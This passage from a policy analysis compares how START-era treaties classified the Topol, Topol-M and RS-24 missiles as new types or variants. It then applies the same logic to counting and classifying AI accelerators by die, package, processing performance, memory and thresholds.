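| Diameter | 1.80 m | 1.86 m | +3.3% | within 5% | within 5% | over 3% |
| Launch weight | 45.1 t | 47.2 t | +4.7% | within 5% | within 10% | not used |
| First stage, as measured for START I's test | 7.4 m | 6.9 m | −6.8% | not used | within 10%, but over the 5% needed with throw-weight | over 3% |
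| Throw-weight | 1,000 kg | 1,200 kg | +20% | over 5% | under 21% | not used |
| **Verdict** | | | | **New type** | **Variant** | **New type** |

Topol-M counts as a new type under both SALT II and New START, but for different reasons. It qualifies under SALT II only because of its throw-weight, since the other differences are below five per cent, though launch weight is only just below. Throw-weight is not a criterion under New START, where the missile qualifies because of its shape.

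Topol-M does not meet any of START I's thresholds for a new type, but its length and diameter differ enough that it must be classed as a variant. It came closest on throw-weight. Its first stage had already changed by more than the required 5 per cent, so another 10 kg of throw-weight would have made it a new type.

With values declared in steps of 50 kg, 1,200 kg was the highest value that could be declared for a missile of Topol's type. Such a close fit is unlikely to be a coincidence, but we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether Soviet negotiators shaped the definition around a planned missile or the designers later worked to the definition. The special rule for successors to the SS-25 does show that both sides had such a missile in mind.

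The first-stage figure depends on how length is defined. Topol-M's whole first stage is 8.04 m long and Topol's is 8.10 m, a difference of less than one per cent, but Topol-M's first-stage motor is 6.8 per cent shorter. If START I had used the length of the whole stage, Topol-M would not have met the 5 per cent condition, and no increase in throw-weight could have made it a new type.

Rounding also makes the verdicts less certain than they look. Declared diameters of 1.80 and 1.86 m could reflect a true difference of anywhere from 2.8 to 3.9 per cent, and the declared lengths a difference of 2.7 to 3.8 per cent. On exact measurements, Topol-M might therefore come within New START's three per cent on both. The motor would still differ by more than three per cent, but the whole first stage would not. The throw-weights are even more uncertain. If each is correct to the nearest 50 kg, the real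 increase could be anywhere from 15 to 26 per cent, a range that includes START I's threshold. A treaty can avoid such disputes by comparing only the declared values, but the rounding rule then becomes part of the definition.

### A missile that had to be new

Variant status suited Russia as long as Topol-M carried one warhead, but by 2005 Russia wanted it to carry more. Sokov (2005) reported in *The Future of Russia's Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Force Clarified* that General Nikolai Solovtsov, commander of Russia's missile forces, had disclosed work on a multiple-warhead Topol-M.

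The reason was largely a shortage of missiles. The 2002 Moscow Treaty allowed each side between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads, but Sokov estimated that Russia would probably have no more than 1,200 by 2013 unless it deployed ICBMs faster. He expected about 120 Topol-Ms in silos. With three warheads each, they would carry 360 instead of 120.

The Topol-M had enough throw-weight to carry multiple warheads. Russia had declared six warheads for the Bulava, a new submarine-launched missile with a provisional throw-weight of 1,150 kg, slightly less than the Topol-M's.

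START I prevented Russia from putting several warheads on Topol-M. Article V, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, barred both sides from increasing the number of warheads attributed to any existing or new type, and from flight-testing a type with more reentry vehicles than that number. A state could lower the number for some existing types, within limits. Topol-M belonged to the same type as Topol, which was attributed one warhead, so Russia could not even test a Topol-M with three. It needed a new type with several warheads attributed to it from the beginning.

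Sokov thought a new type would require expensive tests and, "even worse", real differences from Topol-M. The Russian military had long complained in private that the rule was too restrictive. Sokov expected Moscow to seek a change to the rule through the consultative commission and, if that failed, to demand an amendment as a condition for extending START I beyond December 2009.

On 29 May 2007 Russia tested a missile that it called the RS-24 and presented as new. It had a new front section, reportedly for three to six warheads of the kind designed for the Bulava, but the rest appears to have been a Topol-M. A new front section was not one of START I's six criteria for a new type. The treaty excluded the front section even when measuring a missile's length, so the redesign had no direct effect on the missile's type.

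### Which missile was the baseline?

The RS-24 could still qualify as a new type through throw-weight if Topol was the baseline. Topol-M's first stage differed from Topol's by more than 5 per cent, and the RS-24 appears to have kept that stage. It then needed a throw-weight of at least 1,210 kg, 21 per cent above Topol's 1,000 kg. Topol-M could already carry 1,200 kg, so Russia needed an increase of less than one per cent. If the rounded figure counted, Russia would have had to declare 1,250 kg, but a true value of 1,225 kg, about two per cent above Topol-M's, would have been enough.

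The claim that the RS-24 was a new type fails if Topol-M is the baseline. If the two missiles had the same first stage, the RS-24 did not meet the 5 per cent condition, and its throw-weight was irrelevant. It would have been another version of a single-warhead missile, and testing it with several reentry vehicles would have violated the treaty.

The wording favours comparing the RS-24 with Topol, because a new missile had to differ from each previously declared *type* and Topol-M was only a variant. Russia could therefore ignore Topol-M, even though the RS-24 was much more similar to it than to the original Topol. The changes from Topol to Topol-M and from Topol-M to the RS-24 were each small enough, or nearly small enough, to count as a modification, but together they could add up to a new type.

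The text of the throw-weight protocol also supports a stricter reading, though neither government is known to have argued it in public. The protocol defined the throw-weight of an existing type as the greatest that any missile of that type had demonstrated in flight. Topol-M belonged to the type and had a throw-weight of 1,200 kg. If that figure applied to the whole type, the threshold for the RS-24 was 21 per cent higher, or 1,452 kg, and a slightly improved Topol-M would have fallen far short of it. Whether this threshold applied depends on whether the data base held one throw-weight for the type or a separate one for each variant, and on which of them the parties meant to use.

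### Waiting for the treaty to end

Russia had to report the RS-24's size and weight promptly, but did not have to attribute a throw-weight or a number of warheads to it until the missile stopped being a prototype. If Topol was the baseline, throw-weight determined whether the RS-24 was a new type. Russia could therefore use prototype status, which was reserved for new types, without disclosing the figure needed to show that the missile was one.

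START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009, only two and a half years after the first test. If Russia kept the missile a prototype until then, by flying no more than 20 and deploying none, it would not have to win the argument about throw-weight.

The United States apparently did not challenge the RS-24's status in 2007. It had little reason to start a long dispute about a treaty it did not intend to extend. The later official US analysis of New START for the Senate states that the RS-24 "had been a prototype ICBM under the provisions of the START Treaty". That amounts to accepting that the missile was a new type, because only new types had prototypes under START I. The passage does not identify the parameter on which the RS-24 qualified.

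Russia formally declared the RS-24 an existing type in New START, which the two presidents signed in April 2010. The parties had agreed on the list of existing types by name, so the missile did not have to pass the new three per cent test, which it might have failed in a comparison with Topol-M. It had been a prototype under START I and never had to be given an attributed number of warheads under that treaty.

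American acceptance is weak evidence that the RS-24 met START I's definition. By 2010 START I had expired, and New START would count the warheads each RS-24 actually carried, so the United States had nothing to gain by reopening the question. The Russian claim was defensible if Topol was the baseline and the throw-weight was high enough, but whether either condition held is unclear from the public record.

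### From "old" to "new"

In the 1980s Moscow insisted that the SS-25 was a variant of an older missile, because it had already used the one new type that SALT II allowed. Two decades later it insisted that the RS-24, a descendant of the SS-25, was a new type, because the missile would have been unlawful as a variant of an existing one.

The technical claims also reversed. The case for the SS-25 (Topol) had required a small difference in throw-weight from its predecessor, whereas the RS-24 could qualify as a new type through throw-weight only if the difference from the Topol was large. In both cases, Moscow knew the deciding figure but did not publish it.

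A stricter-looking threshold would not have helped the United States with the RS-24. Under SALT II, a throw-weight difference of more than five per cent was enough by itself to make a missile a new type. If START I had kept that rule, the RS-24 would have been a new type compared with Topol even if it carried no more than Topol-M, and Russia could have given it several warheads without needing the extra 10 kg.

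## Die, package or board: what is being classified

A treaty has to define a single accelerator before it can compare different ones. Defining a single missile was fairly easy because a missile is launched as one object. An accelerator consists of nested levels of hardware, from the die through the package and board to the server. Manufacturers disagree about which level to count, and NVIDIA has changed the level it uses twice since March 2025.

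### One rack, five counts

For example, NVIDIA's Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit, NVIDIA's term for its accelerators) is a package with two dies, 336 billion transistors and 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. TechSpot describes a board with two of these packages and one general-purpose processor, called Vera. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) reports 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors in a full rack, across 18 trays (flat servers that slide into the rack).

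The table shows five ways to count that rack. The last column shows how many racks a state could own under a hypothetical limit of 14,400 accelerators.

| Unit | Number in one rack | Racks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute die | 144 | 100 |
| Package | 72 | 200 |
| Board | 36 | 400 |
| Server (tray) | 18 | 800 |
| Rack | 1 | 14,400 |

A compute die does the arithmetic, as opposed to storing data or handling communication. Even the last row has some support in how people describe these machines. Tom's Hardware writes that the 72 GPUs are connected to "behave as a single accelerator".

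A limit on total computing capacity would depend less on which unit is counted. NVIDIA claims 35 petaFLOPS per package for training in its 4-bit format (a petaFLOPS is a thousand teraFLOPS). The rack therefore has 72 × 35 = 2,520 petaFLOPS, and counting 144 dies at 17.5 each gives the same total. But if one column of a declaration counts dies and another gives the speed of a package, the total doubles to 5,040 petaFLOPS.

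### What each unit catches and misses

Classifying by *die design* puts every product made from the same circuit into one class. The SXM5, PCIe and NVL versions of the H100 would all belong to the GH100 class, and renaming a product or adding memory would not change its class. But these versions differ in speed and power, so one can infer little about what a particular unit can do from its class. The designer holds the design file, and the foundry (the company that makes the dies) holds the masks and the wafer records. An inspector in a data centre normally sees neither these materials nor the die itself, which sits under a heat sink.

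A treaty that counts dies must also specify which dies count. NVIDIA's 40-rack Rubin system contains nearly 20,000 NVIDIA dies, according to The Decoder, but only 1,152 Rubin GPUs. Each GPU has two compute dies, so the system has 2,304 Rubin compute dies, about 12 per cent of the total.

The *package* is closest to what buyers call a chip. Classifying by package captures changes in memory and in the number of dies, so it would distinguish the H200 from the H100. But it hides that two packages may contain the same silicon, and it misses working dies that nobody has packaged yet. The company that assembles the package holds the evidence, and it is often not the foundry.

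*Boards* are easier to inspect, because an operator can pull one out and show its serial number. They also differ in power supply and connections. But a board's contents are not fixed, so a state could halve its number of boards by putting twice as many packages on each. Redesigning a board is also much less work than redesigning a die.

Inspectors could count *servers* by walking through a building and comparing what they see with the operator's records. But they would miss spare accelerators in a storeroom, and they would count a server with eight accelerators the same as one with four. An operator could also replace the accelerators in a server without changing the count.

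### The same name for four times the silicon

NVIDIA's rack names show how a GPU count becomes ambiguous when the unit isn't fixed. The number after "NVL" is the number of GPUs joined by NVLink, the company's fast connection between accelerators. A Blackwell rack, from the generation before Rubin, was called an NVL72 because it held 72 packages, although each package had two dies.

In March 2025 Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said that calling the two-die package one GPU "was wrong". According to Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, each die would count as a GPU from then on. NVIDIA therefore named its planned Rubin rack, which also has 72 packages, the NVL144. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* noted that the amount of silicon had hardly changed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected that the new convention would constantly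 need explaining.

Nvidia named the rack by its die count for less than a year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* (2026) calls it an NVL72 again. The die count was apparently too large a departure from the earlier names, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026).

NVIDIA has used both conventions to name systems built with Rubin Ultra, a planned successor with four compute dies per package. Heise's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains that NVIDIA had called a rack with 144 of these packages the NVL576, counting dies. By 2026 the company was calling that rack the NVL144, counting packages, and had given the name NVL576 to a system of eight racks with 72 packages each.

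| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | 72 Rubin packages, 144 compute dies | 144 Rubin Ultra packages, 576 compute dies |
| NVL576 | 144 Rubin Ultra packages, 576 compute dies | 576 Rubin Ultra packages, 2,304 compute dies |

Both names now stand for four times as many dies as before. NVIDIA gave the speed of the 144-package rack as 15 exaFLOPS (15,000 petaFLOPS) under either name. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA meant to confuse anyone, and few buyers will be misled about the larger system, since Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, expect NVIDIA to make only a small number for testing. But a state that had declared "one NVL576" in 2025 could have taken delivery of a system four times as large without changing its declaration.

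### Chiplets and whole wafers

Other companies divide their silicon differently. AMD's MI300X has eight compute dies, which sit on four dies that handle communication, with eight stacks of memory around them. Depending on the unit used, it counts as one package, eight compute dies or twelve logic dies. A treaty that counted compute dies would give one MI300X four times the weight of one Rubin, although Rubin is newer and faster.

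Huawei's Ascend 910C is, by most accounts, two dies in one package, each much like the single die in the earlier 910B. A treaty that classifies accelerators by package would count the 910C as a new and much faster accelerator, while one that classifies them by die design might not count it as new.

Cerebras leaves the wafer almost whole instead of cutting it into many dies. Its WSE-3 processor is a single piece of silicon of 46,225 mm², about 57 times the area of the H100's die. Each server contains one, so it counts as one die, one package or one server. A state with 1,000 WSE-3s would be counted as having as many accelerators as a state with 1,000 H100s, whichever of those units the treaty used. A treaty that covered both products would therefore need to weight its count by area or speed.

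### Four kinds of change

The unit also determines which changes a treaty notices.

A *stepping* is a revision of the silicon that usually keeps the same product name. In August 2024 NVIDIA disclosed that it had changed a Blackwell mask to improve yield, the share of dies that work. Huang told analysts that "There were no functional changes necessary" (Oreskovic, 2024, *Nvidia blows past expectations with record Q2 earnings but shares fall*). NVIDIA had already shipped samples to customers, according to its finance chief (The Next Platform, 2024), so dies from both sets of masks may have been in use under one name.

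Huang had an interest in defending a delayed product, but his claim is plausible, and anyone with an old and a new chip could test it. A change of this kind can still affect a treaty if inspectors estimate production from the number of wafers. If a wafer has room for 60 dies, raising the yield from 50 to 75 per cent increases the number of working dies from 30 to 45 without making any of them faster.

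Some revisions do more than repair a fault. Patel and colleagues describe the LP35, an accelerator based on technology that NVIDIA licensed from Groq, as a "minor refresh" of the LP30. It stays on the same manufacturing process, but it needs new masks and gains a 4-bit number format. If a treaty measured peak speed at 4 bits, the new format could raise the declared figure considerably. Neither new masks nor the label "minor" is therefore enough to establish whether a chip has changed in a way that matters.

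*Binning* changes the product name, if only by a suffix, while the design and masks stay the same, which is the reverse of a stepping. Two GH100 dies from the same wafer can end up in an H100 SXM5 and an H100 PCIe. These would count as one type under a treaty based on die designs and two under a treaty based on products.

In *repackaging*, the die stays the same but the package changes and normally gets a new name. AMD's MI325X combines the MI300X's compute dies with 256 GB of memory instead of 192. The H200 appears to be a similar case, though matching die area and block count don't prove that its masks are identical to the H100's. In the 910C, a more drastic case, a second die roughly doubles the package's speed. This is the kind of change that most resembles the step from the Topol-M missile to the RS-24.

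A *new architecture* changes both the silicon and the name. Huang called Rubin a "brand-new GPU", and it would count as different under a treaty that classified dies, packages or boards. But manufacturers decide what they call a new architecture. Huang presented Blackwell Ultra as an upgrade with "the same architecture" as Blackwell, but also said that it had one and a half times the arithmetic speed and memory, and a new instruction for attention, a central operation in language models. A new instruction almost certainly means changed circuits, so Blackwell Ultra is probably new at the die level.

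### How American export rules add up the parts

United States export controls already handle packages of several dies by treating the integrated circuit as the unit and adding up what is inside. Under the January 2025 rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), a circuit's total processing performance (TPP, a weighted measure of peak speed) is the sum over all its processing units. Performance density is TPP divided by the *applicable die area*, which includes every logic die with non-planar transistors (the raised kind found in modern processes) but excludes the memory stacks.

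A hypothetical die of 500 mm² with a TPP of 2,500 has a density of 5. A package with two of these dies has a TPP of 5,000 and an area of 1,000 mm², so its density is still 5, but its TPP is now over the threshold of 4,800 for the strictest category. The applicable area also includes logic dies that do no matrix arithmetic, so adding a modern communication die would lower a package's density without making it slower.

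These sums only help if somebody knows what the final package will contain. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a designer could order dies small enough to avoid suspicion and then hire a separate packaging company to combine several of them. The bureau had earlier told foundries to be wary of products with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but by 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits.

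The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export an advanced logic chip, the rule presumes that the chip is in the strictest category. There are three ways to rebut this:

- a designer whom the rule approves or authorises vouches for the chip's performance
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other listed destinations, and vouches for the number of transistors
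- an approved packaging company vouches for the number of transistors

For the last two, the total must be below 30 billion. Packages without high-bandwidth memory have a limit of 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The transistor total covers all the advanced logic dies in the final package. For each die, the company multiplies the area by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 200 mm² die counts as 20 billion transistors. That is within the limit, but a package with two such dies totals 40 billion and exceeds it. The bureau accepts that the result may be far above the true number, and in borderline cases it lets companies estimate the count from the design file.

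The threshold of thirty billion transistors is crude, and is less than half the number on a single H100 die. The bureau preferred it because companies in the supply chain can check it. A foundry knows which process it is using, and can learn from the packaging company how many dies go into the product. The foundry often can't check performance, because its contract may forbid it to analyse the design file, and the file may not contain enough information to determine it.

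The drafting is less careful than the idea. Read literally, the rule sets no higher limit for 2028. Its explanatory text applies the presumption to packages *above* the transistor limits, but one paragraph of the regulation applies it to packages *below* them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction issued a month later, fixed a different error and reprinted that paragraph unchanged. An agency can correct its own regulation when it notices such a mistake, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on what they had meant.

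### Two lists instead of one

A treaty could require each state to declare both dies and packages, in two linked lists. No government is known to have proposed this for chips, so the details here are illustrative.

The first list would contain die designs. Each entry would give the designer, the foundry, the manufacturing process, the die's dimensions and the number of arithmetic blocks in the full design, with a line for every stepping. The second list would contain products, defined as packages. Each entry would give the type and number of dies in the package, the number of arithmetic blocks enabled, the amount of memory and the product's speed. Boards and servers would appear only in the records of where the packages are.

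GH100 would then appear once in the first list, and the three H100 versions (and the H200, if its die is unchanged) would be linked to it in the second. The Blackwell mask change would add an entry only to the first list. A package with a second die of an existing design would add one only to the second, and Rubin would add entries to both. The parties would still have to decide whether the H200 is a new type or a variant, but they would have a record of the shared silicon, which would have helped in the dispute over the SS-13 and the SS-25.

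Keeping separate lists of dies and packages also makes it possible to check one against the other. If a foundry has produced 100,000 working dies of one design, and the state declares 45,000 packages with two of these dies each, then 10,000 dies are unaccounted for. They may be in a warehouse, in the scrap, or in an undeclared product.

Some of the paperwork already exists. For certain designers, the January 2025 rule requires foundries to report every quarter who designed the chips, what the products are called and how many the foundry sold. But these reports go to one government under its own law, and companies have more reason to fear that government than to fear a treaty partner, which would have less power over them.

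Companies would object that the first list exposes trade secrets. This isn't very convincing for dimensions and block counts, since NVIDIA publishes both for GH100. The objection is much stronger for yields and mask revisions, which competitors would like to know and which the balance of dies depends on. The foundry may also be in a country outside the treaty. An agreement between the United States and China would need records from TSMC in Taiwan, which neither party could simply promise.

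The first list only moves the problem of defining a new type down one level, since someone would have to decide how many masks can change before a stepping becomes a new design. The LP35 shows that the answer isn't obvious. A mistake there would do limited damage, because a state that called a new design a stepping would still have to show any gain in speed or memory on the product list.

Comparing the number of dies with the number of packages would work only for chips made after the treaty. Companies have already sold millions of accelerators, and the other side has no reliable count of the dies that went into them. Inspectors could count these older packages in data centres and open a sample, but they would have no production figure to compare the total with.

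## Which differences should make a new type

A treaty that classifies accelerators by package must still list the parameters on which packages can differ and set a threshold for each. START I compared missiles by their stages, propellant, weight and dimensions. The nearest counterpart to a missile's throw-weight is a chip's arithmetic speed, and US export law already has a formula for that.

### Rating a chip's arithmetic

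Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines total processing performance (TPP) as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations in their data sheets, which is why the formula has a 2. The bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Many chips can calculate in several number formats, and the rule uses the format that gives the highest result. It uses the highest rate in the manufacturer's own documents, excluding any gain from sparsity.

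For the H100 SXM, NVIDIA's 16-bit rate without sparsity is 989.5 teraFLOPS. That figure already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. In 8-bit arithmetic the chip is twice as fast and the TPP is the same, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The H100's performance density (TPP divided by die area) is about 19.4. The strictest category of export controls starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 5.92. The H100 has more than three times the 4,800 TPP threshold and more than three times the density threshold.

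Weighting speed by bit length is useful because halving the number of bits often doubles a chip's speed, and the two changes then cancel out in TPP. A new format with half as many bits therefore raises TPP only if the chip runs it more than twice as fast as the longer format.

TPP is a reasonable parameter for a type definition, unlike density, which stays the same when a second identical die is added. But TPP measures only arithmetic performance, and other factors limit much of the work AI chips do.

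### Memory, links, formats and power

*Memory capacity* limits the size of the model a chip can run and the number of users it can serve at once. A language model with 70 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fills 70 GB if each weight takes up 8 bits. An H100 with 80 GB then has 10 GB left for the intermediate results that the model keeps for each conversation. An H200 with 141 GB has 71 GB left, about seven times as much.

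*Memory bandwidth* limits how fast a chip can generate text. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read 70 GB of weights. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes per second and needs about 15 milliseconds. One reading can serve a whole batch of users, and spare memory leaves room for a larger batch, so it also increases how much text a chip can produce per second.

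NVIDIA says the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a language model, 1.9 times as fast as the H100, although the two chips have the same peak arithmetic rates. NVIDIA's figure is preliminary, and it tested the H200 with batches of 32 requests and the H100 with batches of 8. The comparison is still fair, because the H200's extra memory is meant to allow larger batches.

*Chip-to-chip bandwidth* matters most when many chips share one job, as in training a large model. The chips must exchange results at every step, and fast arithmetic is wasted if they spend their time waiting for each other. Serving a model can also depend on this bandwidth. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* points out that the B300, the Blackwell Ultra chip, has twice the B200's network speed between servers, which helps operators who spread one model over many chips.

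*Number formats* determine which work can use the peak rate. Arithmetic in 4 bits is fast but imprecise, so it suits running trained models better than most scientific simulation, which often needs 64 bits. A newer chip can be slower than its predecessor in some formats. According to NVIDIA, a board with eight B200s performs 296 teraFLOPS in 64-bit arithmetic, while one with eight B300s performs only 10. Software can also raise the rate in a given format. NVIDIA rates the newer Rubin chip at 33 teraFLOPS in 64 bits, but at 200 when a program emulates 64-bit matrix arithmetic on circuits built for shorter numbers.

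*Power* limits how many chips a data centre can run and how long each can sustain its top speed. It is a weak way to tell types apart because operators can change it. NVIDIA describes the 700-watt maximum of both the H100 and the H200 as configurable. The figure is more useful to an inspector comparing the number of declared chips with a building's electricity supply.

### A three-way test

The following test is this report's own illustration, modelled on START I. No government is known to have proposed it, and the percentages are only examples. It compares a changed package with every type already declared from the same designer, using data-sheet values for three measured parameters: TPP, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. It treats the number of compute dies in a package as START I treated the number of stages in a missile.

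| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Same product | Same number of compute dies as a declared type, and every measured parameter within 5% of it |
| Variant | Same number of compute dies, at least one measured parameter more than 5% different, and none different by 20% or more |
| New type | Compared with each declared type, a different number of compute dies or a difference of 20% or more in at least one measured parameter |

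Increases and decreases count equally. The test leaves out chip-to-chip bandwidth and power because both can change with the board or its settings, but states would still have to declare them.

The next table gives the values for four chips, all without sparsity. Some documents make the conversion easy, such as Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board*, which lists the H200's rates both with and without sparsity. The arithmetic rates for the B200 and B300 are one-eighth of NVIDIA's figures for an eight-chip board. The B200's memory figures are also one-eighth of the board figures in NVIDIA (2026), and the B300's come from SemiAnalysis. Both chips' power figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*.

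| | H100 SXM | H200 SXM | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit rate, teraFLOPS | 989.5 | 989.5 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit rate, teraFLOPS | 1,979 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 4-bit rate, teraFLOPS | not listed | not listed | 9,000 | 13,500 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 36,000 | 54,000 |
| Memory, GB | 80 | 141 | 180 | 268 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.35 | 4.8 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip-to-chip bandwidth, GB/s | 900 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
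| Maximum power, W | 700 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,400 |

The results depend on whether the test includes memory:

| Change | TPP | Verdict on TPP alone | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Verdict with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to H200 | 0% | Same product | +76% | +43% | New type |
| H100 to B200 | +127% | New type | +125% | +139% | New type |
| B200 to B300 | +50% | New type | +49% | 0% | New type |

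The H200 is the case that should decide whether memory belongs in the test. If the test counted only arithmetic performance, a state could replace every H100 with an H200 and declare nothing, even though it could then serve far more users with the same number of chips. Its training capacity would rise less, because training depends more on arithmetic. A treaty aimed only at training could therefore leave memory out with some justification, but one that also covers running models should include it.

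None of the three comparisons produces a variant, but the H100 NVL would be a variant of the H100 SXM. It has about 16 per cent less TPP, 17.5 per cent more memory and 16 per cent more memory bandwidth. Its chip-to-chip bandwidth is a third lower, so it would be a new type if the test included that parameter.

With memory included, any threshold from 18 to 49 per cent gives the same verdicts for all four comparisons. That is because these products were not designed with the test in mind. A manufacturer that knew the threshold could design a product to fall just below it.

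### A gain in one format

The B300's 4-bit rate is the only part of its arithmetic performance that makes it a new type. It is no faster than the B200 in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so a test based on 16-bit speed would not distinguish the two. The B200's 4-bit rate is twice its 8-bit rate, so its TPP is 36,000 in either format. NVIDIA raised that ratio to three on the B300, which increased TPP by half.

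Rubin shows a similar but larger effect. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for training are 35,000 teraFLOPS in 4 bits, 17,500 in 8 bits and 4,000 in 16 bits. Its TPP is therefore 140,000, nearly four times the B200's, but its 16-bit rate is less than twice the B200's.

A treaty could copy START I's precaution on throw-weight and count a rise in TPP as grounds for a new type only if an older format had also changed, say by 5 per cent in the 16-bit rate. The B300's arithmetic performance would then not make it a new type. I think this condition would be a mistake, because states wanted new types under START I to get a new warhead number, whereas under a limit on computing capacity a state would want to keep the old, lower rating. The extra condition would help it hide a 50 per cent gain.

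It is better to classify chips by TPP and have states declare the rate for every format. If the parties later decide to weight the formats differently, they can recalculate without inspecting the chips again. One argument for ignoring 4-bit arithmetic is that older models and methods may not be able to use it. But NVIDIA's table has a separate 4-bit rate for training on Rubin, so the company evidently expects customers to train models that way.

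### Identical chips that perform differently

The test compares data-sheet values, which are the same for every unit of a model, but the units themselves vary in speed. According to *ClusterBench* (2026), small manufacturing differences affect how fast each die can run and how much current it leaks, and these lead to differences in performance because the chip adjusts its frequency automatically.

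*Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) measured more than 90 per cent of the accelerators in each of five large clusters. For matrix multiplication, running times within a cluster typically varied by 7 to 9 per cent of the median, excluding outliers, some of which took 1.5 times as long as the median chip. The variation was 22 per cent for training an image-recognition model, but only 1 per cent for a task limited by memory.

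Newer hardware has the same problem. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20,000 NVIDIA chips, from the V100 to the H200, and found that matrix multiplication times varied between chips by 1.6 to 14 per cent. When a single chip repeated calculations 1,000 times, its times varied by 1 to 6.5 per cent. *GEM* (Wawdhane, Kumar and Das, 2026) found a larger spread among 128 NVIDIA L40s running a language model. The fastest was 10.8 per cent above the average speed and the slowest 13.2 per cent below it, so the fastest produced 27.7 per cent more text than the slowest.

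A threshold has to be larger than the variation among identical items, or it cannot show that anything has changed. If inspectors applied a 5 per cent threshold to measured speeds, they would find several "variants" among 128 chips of the same model. They might even get different results from the same chip on the same afternoon. States could not prevent this even if they were honest, and a state that was cheating could dismiss a real discrepancy as normal variation.

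A wider tolerance for single chips would help. With a tolerance of 15 per cent on either side of the average, every L40 in that experiment would have passed, and the tolerance would still be below the 20 per cent threshold for a new type. The worst outliers in the older clusters would have failed, but they were slow, and slow chips are of little concern under a treaty that limits computing capacity. A chip that is clearly faster than its declared peak is much stronger evidence of a wrong declaration.

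Inspectors could also compare averages. If the speeds of individual chips have a standard deviation of 4 per cent, the average of 100 randomly chosen chips has a standard error of only 0.4 per cent (4 divided by the square root of 100). A real change of 5 per cent would be easy to detect. But averaging doesn't remove effects that the whole sample shares, such as those of a hot building or old software. Golden and colleagues found that software limits on temperature accounted for 76 per cent of the frequency changes in one of their tests. The parties would therefore have to agree on the test program, the power setting and the temperature as well as the percentage.

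Memory capacity doesn't vary like this, but it still needs a definition. The B200 has 180 GB by NVIDIA's figures and 192 GB, or 6.7 per cent more, according to Tom's Hardware. For the B300, SemiAnalysis lists 268 GB, which it calls "usable", and Tom's Hardware lists 288 GB, so both gaps are probably between usable and installed memory. If one state declared usable memory and the other measured installed memory, an unchanged B200 would wrongly count as a new variant.

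Even copies of the same data sheet can differ. NVIDIA (2025) gives the memory bandwidth of eight B300s as 64 terabytes per second, but another copy from NVIDIA gives 62. The difference is just over 3 per cent, which would not count under the illustrative test but would under a rule as strict as New START's.

### The baseline and gradual change

A threshold has little effect if the treaty compares each chip with the one before it. If a supplier raised a chip's TPP by 5 per cent at a time, and each increase fell below the threshold, every new chip would count as the same product. After 15 steps, the chip would have 2.08 times the original's TPP (1.05 to the power of 15), and the state would not have declared any change.

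Comparing each chip with every declared type prevents this. If the original type has a declared TPP of 10,000, the first improved chip has 10,500 and counts as the same product. The second has 11,025, which is 10.25 per cent above the declared value, so the state must declare it as a variant. The fourth has about 12,155, more than 20 per cent above the original, so it is a new type. If the supplier keeps improving the chip in equal percentage steps, the state will have to declare two more new types, at the eighth and twelfth steps, before the chip's speed has doubled.

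The treaty must also fix the baseline at the type's original value, so that variants do not change it. In the RS-24 case, a baseline that rose with the best variant would have helped the United States, because it would have made a new type harder to claim. In a chip treaty, the same rule would help a state that wanted to avoid declaring a new type. If the baseline rose with each variant, four successive improvements of 19 per cent would double the type's speed.

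As the list grows, a chip may be close to more than one type. If two types are rated at 10,000 and 12,155, a chip rated at 11,000 is within 20 per cent of both, and its owner would prefer the lower rating. The simplest solution is to keep each variant's own declared values and use them in any total.

The date of the baseline matters too, because manufacturers revise their early figures, as NVIDIA did with the H100's memory bandwidth. NVIDIA labels its current Rubin figures as preliminary, so they could also change. A treaty could avoid this by permanently fixing the baseline at the values in the final data sheet when a state receives its first units.

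### Counting capacity instead of types

One could object that classification is unnecessary. If what matters is how much computing a state can do, a treaty could add up the capacity of all the state's chips and ignore their types. This would also avoid sudden jumps at a threshold. Under the test above, increasing the difference from the original chip from 19 to 21 per cent turns a variant into a new type, but it adds just 2 per cent of the original chip's capacity to the total.

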